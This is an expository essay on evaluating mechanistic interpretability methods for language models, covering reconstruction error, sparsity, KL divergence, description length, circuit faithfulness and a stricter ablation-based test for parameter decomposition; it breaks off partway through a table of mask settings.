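# Evaluating interpretability methods on real language models without ground truth: reconstruction and sparsity as evidence

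## Why a real language model offers no correct answer to check against

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers divide a network into parts, propose a role for each part, and then test the proposal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) compares this procedure to reverse engineering an engine or a piece of software. An engine has a parts list, but a large language model has none, so researchers have no correct answer, or ground truth, against which to check a proposed division. They rely on indirect evidence instead, mostly reconstruction (how closely the proposed parts reproduce the model's output) and sparsity (how few parts that takes on any one input).

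### The model and the measurements

A language model takes in text split into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Most current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector of numbers for each token position and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between positions, using several "heads" that run in parallel. MLP layers (multi-layer perceptrons) transform the vector at each position separately, using units called neurons. Every layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. The weights are the numbers in the matrices that the layers multiply by, and they stay fixed after training. The activations are the vectors the model computes for a particular text, so they change with the input.

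A decomposition can divide the activations or the weights. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Transcoders are sparse networks that imitate a layer's input-output function. Parameter decomposition splits the weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, splitting 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, the product of one column vector and one row vector, so it responds to a single direction in the incoming activations and contributes along a single direction to the result. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use at the end, and on average 205 of them counted as active at each token position.

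The usual score for a language model is its cross-entropy (CE) loss, the average of −ln *p* over many tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The 67-million-parameter target model (the model under study) scored 2.71 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 15 on the right token. Guessing evenly among the 50,277 tokens of its vocabulary would score about 10.8. The CE degradation is the rise in loss when a decomposition replaces the target model's original computation.

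Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole probability distributions. For the target model's distribution P and the replacement's distribution Q, it is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all tokens, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. Suppose the target model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the replacement gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first candidate comes next, both models have the same CE loss on that token, but the KL divergence is about 0.42 nats. A replacement can therefore predict text as well as the target model while matching its distribution poorly.

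Both measures use ablation, which means removing a part of the model or scaling it down and running the model again. If the output hardly changes, that part was unnecessary for that input. A reconstruction test ablates everything a method has marked as inactive and measures how much of the original output remains.

### Small networks where the answer is known

In a sufficiently small network, researchers can work out the parts in advance. The standard specimen comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Its input is a list of numbers called features, most of them zero at any given time. The network multiplies this list *x* by a matrix *W* to squeeze it into fewer dimensions, expands it again with the transpose of *W*, adds a constant *b* and sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU:

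x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The network is trained to reproduce its input. Two dimensions offer only two perpendicular directions, but if the features are rarely active together, the network can store five features in directions that aren't perpendicular, with some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

The parts of this network are easy to identify because its matrix has one column per feature, and a column matters only when its feature is present. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) used that fact in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* to test their method, SPD, the direct predecessor of the 2026 method. For each true column, they found the subcomponent closest to it in direction and calculated the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions are identical. The average was 1.000, both for five features in two dimensions and for forty features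 in ten, and the lengths matched to within about one per cent. SPD had room for twenty subcomponents in the five-feature network, and the fifteen extra ones shrank to almost nothing.

A harder variant has an identity matrix in the middle, which leaves its input unchanged. The expected answer is then five subcomponents for the columns and two that together make up the identity matrix. SPD found all seven, but an earlier method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), failed on this network.

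Even toy networks do not always have a clear correct answer. One of the test networks computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons. SPD split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one per function, as Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey had expected. They had at first been unsure whether the matrix leading out of the neurons held 100 mechanisms or a single large one. APD had found 100, and SPD found one. They favor SPD's result because its parts match the original neurons' contributions more closely and because it fits a theory that was then unpublished, and they attribute APD's result to a badly chosen setting. They may well be right, but they had to argue for an answer in a network with only one hidden layer, even though the test was supposed to supply one.

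Christensen and Smith (2025) had a similar difficulty in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, where they remark that ground truth is hard to establish even for small, toy transformers and that their evidence comes largely from ablations. They studied a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. A special token appears once somewhere in the sequence and again at the end, and the model must predict the token that followed the first appearance. To do this, it has to mark the token that came after the special one, then retrieve that token's identity at the end of the sequence. SPD recovered this circuit, with one subcomponent in each of five attention matrices and eleven in the sixth, which carries the token's identity. Christensen and Smith believe that distinguishing 128 possible tokens takes more than one direction. This explanation is sensible, but they reached it after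 seeing the result.

### Networks built from a known program

Researchers can also know the correct answer by choosing a model's computation before building the model, and an interpretability method that then reports a different computation is wrong. In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built a compiler that turns short human-readable programs into transformer weights. One of their programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far were the letter "x". The compiled model has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input, one marks whether the current token is an "x", and one holds the running fraction. One MLP layer computes the marker, the next attention layer averages it over the preceding positions, and the remaining two layers do nothing.

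Getting enough such programs is somewhat difficult, but manageable. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) collects 121 of them with their compiled weights. Thurnherr and Scheurer tried to have GPT-4-turbo write the programs, but it got only 57 of 101 test programs right, and people had to write the rest.

The more serious problem is that compiled transformers are unrealistic. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, note that most of their weights and activations are zero and that none of their features are in superposition. They trained more natural-looking networks to follow a known circuit. During training, they overwrote an intermediate value in the network with the value it would have had on a different input, did the same in the reference program, and penalised any difference between the two outputs. They also overwrote values outside the intended circuit and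 penalised any change in the output, because otherwise a network can answer correctly, with the circuit's nodes behaving as intended, while other nodes contribute to the answer. The resulting collection of 86 transformers is useful for comparing methods. On its 16 main models, one circuit-finding method beat another with a p-value of about 0.0004, where an earlier comparison had been much less clear. Yet nearly all of these networks perform a single small task, and Gupta and colleagues concede that the networks have too few features to show superposition, the condition that makes language models hard to interpret. Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method, well short of full validation.

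### What goes missing in a trained language model

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) apply their variant of parameter decomposition, which looks only for the mechanisms behind chosen inputs, to a toy network and a language model. On the toy network, with three chosen inputs, it recovered exactly the three expected mechanisms. They write that there is no ground truth to compare against on the language model, so they use consistency checks, such as whether two runs from different random starting points agree.

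Part of the reason is that developers do not write the model's program; they design a training process that sets its weights. Researchers also cannot assume that the model solves a problem the way a person would. Sharkey and colleagues recall a small transformer that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network used a Fourier transform instead of adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. A correct decomposition of that network would have failed a test against the obvious human algorithm.

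The architecture also doesn't identify the model's functional parts. Single neurons, the natural candidates, often respond to several unrelated things, and so do attention heads. Whole layers appear to be too coarse a unit, since some representations seem to span several of them. Training does not force a model to reserve separate dimensions for each variable, as compilation does.

A model's weights do not determine a single correct decomposition. Any weight matrix W is the sum of W − R and R, for every matrix R of the same size. Requiring each part to have rank one does not make the decomposition unique. The two-by-two identity matrix in the toy network above is the sum of two rank-one matrices along *any* pair of perpendicular directions, and there are infinitely many such pairs. Activations have a similar freedom. Elhage and colleagues note that applying an invertible transformation to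 a model's word vectors, and undoing it in the weights that follow, leaves everything the model computes the same but changes what the individual coordinates of the word vectors mean. Decomposition methods choose among the candidates by adding preferences, typically for few active parts and for simple ones. These preferences may be good guides to how networks work, but researchers choose them rather than derive them from the weights.

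Finally, a network may not have a true list of parts at all. In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues say that components with all the properties they ask for are strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms. They add in a footnote that this requires first accepting, philosophically, that such mechanisms exist in non-toy networks. They also assume that a network uses different mechanisms on different inputs, because without that modularity it would have no separable parts to find. Sharkey and colleagues report similar uncertainty about activations, noting that the field has no satisfactory formal definition of a "feature" and that the superposition hypothesis may be true or merely convenient.

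If a language model has distinct mechanisms that are only hidden, every published decomposition is already right or wrong, and better tools may one day show which. If the model has no such mechanisms, a decomposition has nothing to match and can be judged only by whether it is useful for prediction or editing.

### The inference that replaces the check

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that if a method has found the mechanisms a model uses on some input, running those mechanisms alone should approximately reproduce the model's output on that input. If the mechanisms don't reproduce it, the method has missed something important or picked out something spurious. They therefore call good reconstruction "a necessary (though not sufficient) condition" for a decomposition to match the model's computation.

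Failure to reconstruct the model counts against a decomposition, but not decisively, because reconstruction only has to be approximate, and there is neither an agreed threshold for the error nor a theory that sets one. In one model, substituting the decomposition raised the loss from 2.71 to between 2.72 and 3.02, depending on how the parts marked as inactive were treated, and it is unclear how large a rise would refute the decomposition.

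Success is harder to interpret, as a compiled model shows. Lindner and colleagues took a transformer compiled to sort numbers and trained a compressed version, with fewer dimensions, to match both its intermediate results and its answers. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between the two models' layer outputs stayed around 0.8, where 1 would mean agreement. The original marks each token's target position by switching on one of many dimensions, while the compressed model seems to store the position as a single number. Someone who saw only the answers would have called the two models equivalent. Lindner and colleagues could detect the difference because the original was a known program with labeled inner variables.

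A successful reconstruction is therefore weaker evidence the more easily a wrong decomposition could have passed the same test. It is difficult to find out how easily that could happen in a language model. Gupta and colleagues observe that validating a test requires seeing whether it can tell true circuits from false ones, and that the true circuits are unknown in the models people care about. The lack of ground truth thus leaves both the decompositions and the tests unvalidated.

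### Three meanings of "faithfulness"

The literature uses "faithful" for three properties that need to be distinguished here. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues call a decomposition faithful if its parts sum to the target model's weights, and Christensen and Smith follow them. The 2026 paper renames this property "parameter faithfulness". In research on circuits, the word usually concerns behaviour. Gupta and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the network still performs the task after everything outside the circuit is ablated. Lindner and colleagues call an account faithful if it is true to the mechanisms a model has learned, which is close to what the 2026 paper calls "mechanistic faithfulness".

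A decomposition can have one of these properties without the others. W − R and R sum exactly to the weights, but we learn nothing about mechanisms from them. A transcoder may preserve behaviour well even though its weights were never part of the target model. The compressed sorting model behaves like the original but computes that behaviour differently.

Nobody can measure the third meaning directly in a language model. Bushnaq and colleagues instead require every subset of the parts that includes the important ones to reproduce the model's outputs. This is a much stricter test than removing all the unimportant parts at once, but it still tests only behaviour.

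## The case that a few parts reproducing the output is evidence

A decomposition that keeps every part active can reproduce the model's output perfectly and explain nothing. Reconstruction is informative only when it needs few parts, and the usual case for SAEs, transcoders and circuits rests on achieving both accuracy and sparsity. If about 200 parts out of 10,000 are enough to predict the model's prediction on one token, and a different 200 are enough on the next, the decomposition has reduced a large computation to a small one. Most arbitrary decompositions would not allow this. Splitting a weight matrix along random directions, for example, produces pieces that nearly all matter a little on nearly every token. On this view, a short and accurate account of a model may still be wrong, but it is unlikely to have arisen by chance.

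The argument assumes that the model uses its parts sparsely. The usual reason, given by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, is that a large body of text covers many concepts while any one sentence contains only a few. Superposition is another reason to expect sparsity, since it works only if few features are active together. Neither reason proves that the real parts are sparse, but they make it sensible to look for sparse decompositions.

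### Measuring the error

An SAE is the simplest case. It takes an activation vector x and computes

z = ReLU(Ex + a)

x̂ = Dz + b

where the matrices E and D and the constants a and b come from training. Each entry of z, known as a latent, gives the strength of one dictionary direction, and most latents are zero on any given token. The vector x̂ is the reconstruction of x.

The activation error is the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖², averaged over many tokens. Its size depends on the scale of the activations, so Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, divide it by the error of always guessing the mean activation x̄:

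normalised activation error = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

A score of 0 is perfect, and a score of 1 is no better than the constant guess. One minus the score is the "variance explained".

Activation error weights all directions equally, although later layers may depend on a tiny component of x and not use a large one. Researchers therefore also replace x with x̂, run the remaining layers and measure how much the cross-entropy loss increases.

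Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, were among the first to train SAEs on language models. When they replaced the residual stream at one layer of a 70-million-parameter model with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the CE loss, so the CE degradation was ln(40/25), or 0.47 nats. The typical probability on the correct token fell from 1 in 25 to 1 in 40, a large drop for replacing a single layer.

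KL divergence does not depend on which token came next. In the earlier example, where the probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) became (0.5, 0.1, 0.4), the CE loss stays the same only if the first token comes next. It rises by ln 4, about 1.39 nats, if the second comes next, and falls by the same amount if the third does. The average of these changes, weighted by the target model's probabilities, is 0.4 × 1.39 − 0.1 × 1.39, or about 0.42 nats, which is the KL divergence.

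KL divergence is the average CE degradation one would see if the text were sampled from the target model's predictions. Real text doesn't match those predictions exactly, so the two measures can differ. CE degradation can be negative if the replacement happens to predict the text better than the target model does. KL divergence is therefore the better measure of whether a replacement behaves like the target model.

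### Putting the loss on a scale

It is hard to say whether a CE degradation of 0.2 nats is good. A common solution is to compare it with the damage from removing the activations altogether. If H is the target model's loss, H* the loss with the reconstruction and H₀ the loss after the removal, then

fraction of loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

The result depends heavily on how the activations are removed. Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the reconstructed loss is 3.2. Zero ablation, which sets the activations to zero, might raise the loss to 9.0, so the fraction recovered would be 5.8/6.0, or 96.7%. Mean ablation, which sets them to their average, might raise it only to 5.0, so the fraction would be 1.8/2.0, or 90%. The decomposition and its error of 0.2 nats are the same in both cases, but the unrecovered share is three times as large with mean ablation.

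Zero ablation produces the higher scores here because it feeds the later layers an input they would never receive in normal operation. Gao and colleagues object to it because, when removal causes a very high loss, even a poor reconstruction gets a high score. Their SAE with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4, recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure.

They preferred to ask how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as the reconstructed one. For the same SAE, substituting the reconstruction at a single layer made GPT-4 about as good at predicting text as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

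Bushnaq and colleagues use a version of this measure that they call pretraining compute recovered. They find the point in the target model's training run when its validation loss equalled the decomposed model's loss, and report the fraction of training compute used by then. With all subcomponents active, the decomposed model's loss is 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the target model, and this corresponds to 82.4% of the compute. The worst published loss, 3.02, corresponds to 8.0%.

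These figures differ so much because loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so the last few hundredths of a nat take most of the compute. If the baseline were 10.8 nats, the loss from guessing evenly among all tokens, the fraction of loss recovered would be about 96% for the setting with 8.0% compute recovered.

Compute recovered is probably the less misleading of the two scales, because it shows how much compute a small rise in loss represents for a well-trained model. But it depends on an arbitrary choice of comparison. Gao and colleagues compare the reconstruction with other language models, while Bushnaq and colleagues compare it with earlier stages of the same model, and the two procedures can give different results. Once the target model and the baseline are fixed, both scales are conversions of the CE loss, so they cannot detect errors that the CE loss misses, such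 as the swapped probabilities in the example above.

### Counting the parts

The usual measure of sparsity is L0 per token, the number of active parts at each position, averaged over T positions:

L0 = (1/T) × Σₜ (number of latents that are not zero at position t)

For parameter decomposition, L0 counts the subcomponents whose predicted causal importance is above a threshold, and for circuits it counts attention heads or the connections between them. The same L0 can therefore mean different things for different methods.

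A count changes in jumps, which makes it awkward to minimise by gradient descent. Cunningham and colleagues instead trained their SAEs to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + α × Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The second term penalises the total strength of the latents, and α sets its weight relative to accuracy. The penalty pushes weak latents to zero but also shrinks the strong ones. Gao and colleagues removed the penalty and kept only the k largest latents on each token, which fixes L0 at k.

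Researchers train several decompositions with different values of α or k to get a curve of loss against sparsity. One method beats another outright if its loss is lower at every L0. Bushnaq and colleagues justify the comparison by Occam's razor, provided the parts being counted contain similar amounts of computational machinery. Otherwise, a method could easily reduce its count by making each part bigger.

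Good reconstruction can be trivial at either end of the curve. Any vector in 768 dimensions is a weighted sum of 768 independent directions, so reconstruction becomes easy as L0 approaches the width of the residual stream. At the other end, Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with infinitely many latents could reconstruct everything with one active at a time, by reserving a latent for every possible activation, a solution they call "completely structure-less and uninteresting". A good position on the curve is therefore evidence for a decomposition only if its dictionary is limited in size and its L0 is well below the number of dimensions.

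The shape of the curve might also be informative. If a model used a definite number of parts on each token, the error should fall steeply until the decomposition included all of them and then level off. Cunningham and colleagues found a smooth trade-off with no such bend. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse directions, though they said it would take many more experiments to confirm. The inference is fairly weak, because different tokens may need different numbers of parts, and averaging over them would smooth out the bend. Still, the curve doesn't show how many parts are real.

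Cunningham and colleagues also ran an experiment that supports the case for sparsity more directly. They gave a model a sentence in which one person hands something to another, then tried to change its prediction to the one it made for a version with a different recipient. They replaced the SAE's latents with their values from the second sentence, a few at a time, and measured the KL divergence from the desired prediction. They needed fewer changes with a sparse dictionary than with principal components, the directions that capture the most variance. A dictionary trained with α = 0, and so without pressure towards sparsity, did not have this advantage. The sparse directions therefore isolated something the model used for the task, although the sparsest dictionaries could not get as close to the desired prediction because their reconstructions were less accurate.

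### Short descriptions and chance

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, give the appeal to Occam's razor a precise form. Suppose that one person wants to send a model's activations to another, within an agreed margin of error. The sender can transmit the dictionary once and then, for each token, list the active latents and their strengths. The cost of the dictionary stays fixed as the text grows, so over a long text nearly all the cost comes from the lists. If the dictionary has N latents and each strength takes B bits, the list for one token takes at most about

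L0 × (B + log₂ N) bits

since log₂ N bits are enough to say which latent is meant. For a published SAE on GPT-2, with 65 active latents out of 25,000 and seven bits for each strength, this is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly, at seven bits each, takes 5,376. Under the principle of minimum description length (MDL), the best account is the shortest one that stays within the margin of error.

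Under any fixed code, most data have no short description, because there are far fewer short messages than long ones. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of a given length can be shortened by 20 bits or more. If the message reproduces the data exactly, a large saving is therefore unlikely to be an accident and is very strong evidence that the data contain some regularity.

An SAE doesn't reproduce the activations exactly, which weakens the argument considerably. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is slightly unfair because the GPT-2 SAE explains only 93% of the variance. Allowing this error could account for most of the saving. Sending Gaussian noise with an error of 7% of the variance takes ½ × log₂(1/0.07) bits per number, by a standard result in information theory, or about 1,470 bits for 768 numbers. Pure noise would compress almost as well as the SAE compresses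 GPT-2's activations. The SAE needs somewhat fewer than 1,405 bits, since that figure is an upper bound, but a convincing version of the argument would have to compare the SAE with other codes at the same error.

MDL is more useful for choosing between SAEs. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained a range of them on images of handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. The SAEs with the lowest L0 had very large dictionaries, and their features looked like entire digits from the training set. Those with a high L0 had features that were small fragments of digits. The SAE with the shortest description had an L0 in between, and its features resembled pen strokes that many digits share, which is roughly how a person would describe a digit.

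Lowering L0 can even make the description longer. Suppose that two features, A and B, are each present 10% of the time, independently of each other. An SAE with one latent for each has an average L0 of 0.2, and specifying which latents are active takes 0.938 bits per token. With three latents instead, for "A only", "B only" and "both", L0 would fall to 0.19 but the description would grow to 0.954 bits. If the two features nearly always occurred together, the three-latent version would have a shorter description as well as a lower L0. Choosing the SAE with the lowest L0 would therefore select the three-latent version in both cases, while choosing the one with the shortest description would select it only when the combination is common enough.

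MDL should also rule out the SAE with one latent for every possible activation. Ayonrinde and colleagues put its cost at 13,993 bits per token, but this appears to be a slip: their formula adds the seven bits to log₂ N, and they seem to have multiplied. Adding gives about 2,006 bits, which is less than the cost of sending the activations directly. Such an SAE fails for another reason, which is that its dictionary needs a new entry for every new activation and so grows with the text. (Bushnaq and colleagues use a similar lookup table, built from weights, to argue for a stricter reconstruction test.)

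A short description may also be unintelligible, as a compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement they call independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several active features together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations. Without it, a person would have to consider every one of far too many combinations of features.

A list of latents describes a model's activations, which are the results of its computation. Bushnaq and colleagues aim for a short description of the parameters used on each input, but they say this is also only a proxy for a short description of the computation. They have no principled measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. The MDL argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than its users want. A short, accurate account probably captures a regularity, but that regularity may be in the text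 or the activations rather than in how the model computes.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Circuit research applies the same reasoning to a single task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, completes sentences about two named people, one of whom gives something to the other. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that isn't repeated. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads that does most of the task. The circuit makes up 1.1% of the model's attention heads, counting each head separately at each token position.

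Their measure of performance, F, is the average logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one. A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. For the full model M, F was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the correct name. To test a circuit C, they ablated every head outside it and measured F again.

They chose mean ablation over zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value, later layers may rely on a head's average output, and zero ablation gave noisy results. They averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, so the ablated heads still conveyed that a name was present but no longer helped identify the right one.

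They then set three criteria. *Faithfulness* requires the circuit to perform like the full model:

|F(M) − F(C)| is small

*Completeness* requires the two to stay alike when the same heads are removed from both. For every set K of heads in the circuit,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| is small

*Minimality* requires every head to matter in some situation. For each head v in the circuit, there must be a set K of other heads in the circuit such that

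|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| is large

Completeness is necessary because models can contain redundant parts. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to give the answer. One circuit alone would pass the faithfulness test, although the model uses both. But if K is that entire circuit, removing it leaves nothing of the proposed explanation, while the model still performs the task with the other circuit, which shows that the explanation is incomplete.

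Something like this occurs in GPT-2 small. The heads that copy the correct name to the output appeared to be essential, but when Wang and colleagues ablated all of them, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which normally do little of the copying, had taken over.

The circuit passed the faithfulness test reasonably well, with a difference of 0.46, or 13% of the full model's score. Every head also made a difference of at least 1% of that score in some situation. The completeness result depended on how Wang and colleagues chose K. Random choices, and choices that removed one type of head, suggested that the circuit was complete. But a greedy search, which built K one head at a time to maximize the mismatch, found sets with a mismatch of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's score.

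They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup heads. It was smaller than the 26-head circuit and, with a faithfulness difference of only 0.1, closer to the full model. Anyone judging by size and reconstruction alone would have preferred it. Yet random removals easily showed that it was incomplete, because it lacked the heads that take over when others are removed. This is a counterexample to the view that the shortest accurate account is the best one, in a network where the missing parts were known to exist. However, the greedy search found about equally large failures in both circuits, so the larger one was only a partial improvement.

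The faithfulness formula is part of the problem. It averages over sentences before subtracting, so a circuit that does too well on some sentences and too badly on others can still score near zero. It also covers only two names out of the whole vocabulary. A low score is therefore much weaker evidence than a low KL divergence.

Researchers still score circuits by faithfulness. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports faithfulness for circuits that keep 5% of a model's connections and shows how it changes with circuit size, much as SAE researchers plot loss against L0. It also includes tests in which circuits found on one version of the name task are evaluated on others, such as passive sentences or sentences with three people. These tests make an accidental match less likely, because a circuit that suits only one sentence pattern should fail on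 the rest.

### Why researchers added other measures

The people who developed these scores did not regard them as sufficient. Gao and colleagues say that the purpose of an SAE is to find features that are useful for applications, and that improving the curve of error against sparsity is not an end in itself. They added three measures to the loss:

- whether any single latent can predict the answer to one of 61 yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its sentiment is positive;
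- whether a simple pattern of words can predict when a latent is active, without also matching many cases where it is inactive;
- whether ablating one latent changes the scores of only a few output tokens.

SAEs with more latents generally did better on all of these measures. Allowing more active latents (a higher L0) improved the first and third measures but made the latents harder to explain by word patterns, so the best L0 depends on what the researcher wants from the SAE.

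By 2025 the curve had become the main way to compare new SAE designs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) call it "necessary but not sufficient" in *SAEBench*, and they built eight measures to supplement it. Some test whether individual latents match recognisable concepts, and others test whether a researcher can change one fact or remove one kind of knowledge without disturbing the rest. They applied the measures to more than 200 SAEs of seven types.

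A researcher who went by the traditional curve of reconstruction against sparsity would have rejected the Matryoshka SAE, which did slightly worse than other SAEs on that curve but separated concepts considerably better. This advantage grew with the size of the dictionary.

Karvonen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to sparsity itself. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with one latent for "pig" and another for "mammal" needs two active latents whenever a pig is mentioned. It needs only one if the "pig" latent carries both meanings and the "mammal" latent represents every mammal except pigs. Pressure for sparsity favors this solution, known as feature absorption, because it lowers L0 without worsening reconstruction. But it makes the explanation worse, because the "mammal" latent seems to represent a general concept and has arbitrary exceptions.

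Newer measures have not made reconstruction obsolete. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that none of the other quality measures he examined distinguishes between SAEs as clearly and consistently as activation error does. Researchers may well keep using reconstruction for this reason, even where it does not quite measure what they want to know.

Similar outputs are weaker evidence of a similar mechanism when the sparse network replaces a computation instead of rewriting its result. In 2025 Anthropic researchers used transcoders, which replace computations, to study which concepts a language model represents when it adds numbers or has just written the first line of a poem. Bushnaq and colleagues call transcoders replacement models and warn that such models often have much wider layers than the original and different nonlinear units. A replacement can therefore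 perform computations that the original architecture could not, and it may learn a different internal structure while giving similar outputs. A low loss and a low L0 show that a sparse network can approximate the original's outputs, but a further test, such as intervening on the original model, is needed to show that the original computes them the same way.

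## The case for requiring reconstruction under every permitted ablation

The usual reconstruction test removes all the inactive parts at once, which Bushnaq and colleagues consider too weak. They argue that if a part is unnecessary on some input, removing it or scaling it down should not change the output, whatever happens to the other unnecessary parts. They therefore require a decomposition to reproduce the output under every combination of full and partial ablations of the parts it treats as unnecessary.

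### Two parts that cancel

The two tests can give different results when two parts push the output in opposite directions. Suppose that, on some token, one part adds 5 to the logit of the word "cat" and another subtracts 5. Ablating both leaves the logit unchanged, so under the usual test, neither counts as needed. If we instead multiply the first part by 0.9 and the second by 0.2, they contribute +4.5 and −1, and the logit rises by 3.5. That makes "cat" about 33 times as likely relative to any other word.

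Multipliers like these are called masks. The logit in this example changes by 5 × (first mask − second mask), so it stays the same whenever the two masks are equal, such as when both parts are removed or both are halved. The logit changes most, by 5, when one part is fully on and the other is off.

Under the stricter test, both parts count as needed on this token. This closes a loophole in the usual test, which lets anyone add two more parts to a decomposition, R and −R, for an arbitrary matrix R. The parts still sum to the model's weights, and R and −R can count as inactive everywhere, so they don't raise L0. The stricter test lets them count as inactive only if adding R alone would leave the output unchanged.

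The stricter test can also be too strict. For example, a mechanism may consist of two pieces whose effects cancel whenever the mechanism is idle. On those inputs, the mechanism is unneeded if a decomposition treats it as one part, but both pieces are needed if it treats them separately. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their method is somewhat stricter than necessary because it tests small pieces of the weights and groups them only afterwards. They don't know whether this causes serious problems in practice.

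### Splitting the weights

Some of a network's weights make no difference on a given input. For example, a matrix has no effect along directions absent from the incoming activations, and the weights into a ReLU neuron have no further effect when the neuron outputs zero. The aim is to find pieces of the weights that the model tends to use, or not use, as a unit.

For each weight matrix W, the method learns pairs of vectors U and V such that

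W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

Each term is a subcomponent that responds to the direction V and writes along the direction U. The number of subcomponents, C, can exceed the number of rows or columns. In the 67-million-parameter model, some attention matrices are 768 by 768, but Bushnaq and colleagues gave each of them 1,024 subcomponents. Without the extra subcomponents, the method could not represent mechanisms in superposition.

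The subcomponents don't add up to W exactly. The difference is the Delta-component:

Δ = W − (U₁V₁ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ)

Including Δ makes the sum exact by definition. But unlike a subcomponent, Δ can have any rank, so it could contain much of the model's computation without explaining any of it. Bushnaq and colleagues guard against this by penalising the size of its entries. They also treat Δ as unneeded on every token, so a test may remove it, keep it or scale it down, and the output must stay the same each time. If Δ contained important computation, removing it would damage the output.

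### Predicting what is needed

Each subcomponent has a causal importance, g, at each token position. If g is 0, removing all or part of the subcomponent should not change the output. If g is 1, none of it can be removed. If g is 0.95, up to five per cent of it can safely be removed.

Working out these values by experiment would take far too many runs, so a second neural network learns to predict them. In the 2026 work, this network is an eight-layer transformer. At each position, it takes the 27,648 activations that enter the target model's 24 matrices and produces 38,912 causal importances. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the target model has. It also attends in both directions, so its prediction at one position can depend on later tokens, which the target model could not have used there.

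The causal importance sets a lower limit on the mask:

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. If g = 0.3 and r = 0.5, then m = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Changing r moves this subcomponent's mask anywhere between 0.3 and 1, but never lower. With g = 1 the mask is always 1, and with g = 0 it equals r.

To run a test, the researchers multiply every subcomponent by its mask, add them up (with the masked Δ) and use the resulting matrix W′ in place of W. The masks differ between token positions, so the model effectively runs with slightly different weights at each one. If f(x | W) is the model's output on input x with weights W, the requirement is that

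f(x | W′) ≈ f(x | W) for every possible choice of the r values

Practical tests can only sample the permitted masks, because there are too many to check in full. About 205 of the nearly 10,000 subcomponents are active at a typical position, so more than 9,700 could vary there. Even if each could only be fully on or fully off, the number of combinations at one position would have more than 2,900 digits.

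### Five ways to set the masks

Bushnaq and colleagues report results for five kinds of mask. The last column below shows the mask for a subcomponent with causal importance 0.3.

| Test mode | How the mask is set | Mask when g = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 1 for every subcomponent | 1 |
| Causal importance as mask | m = g, so r = 0 | 0.3 |
| Rounded | 1 if g is above a threshold, otherwise 0 | 1 with a threshold of 0 or 0.1; 0 with a threshold of 0.5 |
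| Stochastic | r drawn evenly between 0 and 1 | Between 0.3 and 1, on average 0.65 |
| Adversarial | r chosen by an optimiser to do as much damage as possible | Between 0.3 and 1, depending on what the optimiser finds |

The unmasked mode checks whether the subcomponents, without Δ, add up to something that behaves like the target model. It doesn't provide evidence about which subcomponents are needed on a particular input. Rounded masks are most similar to the usual test of SAEs and circuits, because they keep the parts marked as needed and remove the rest.

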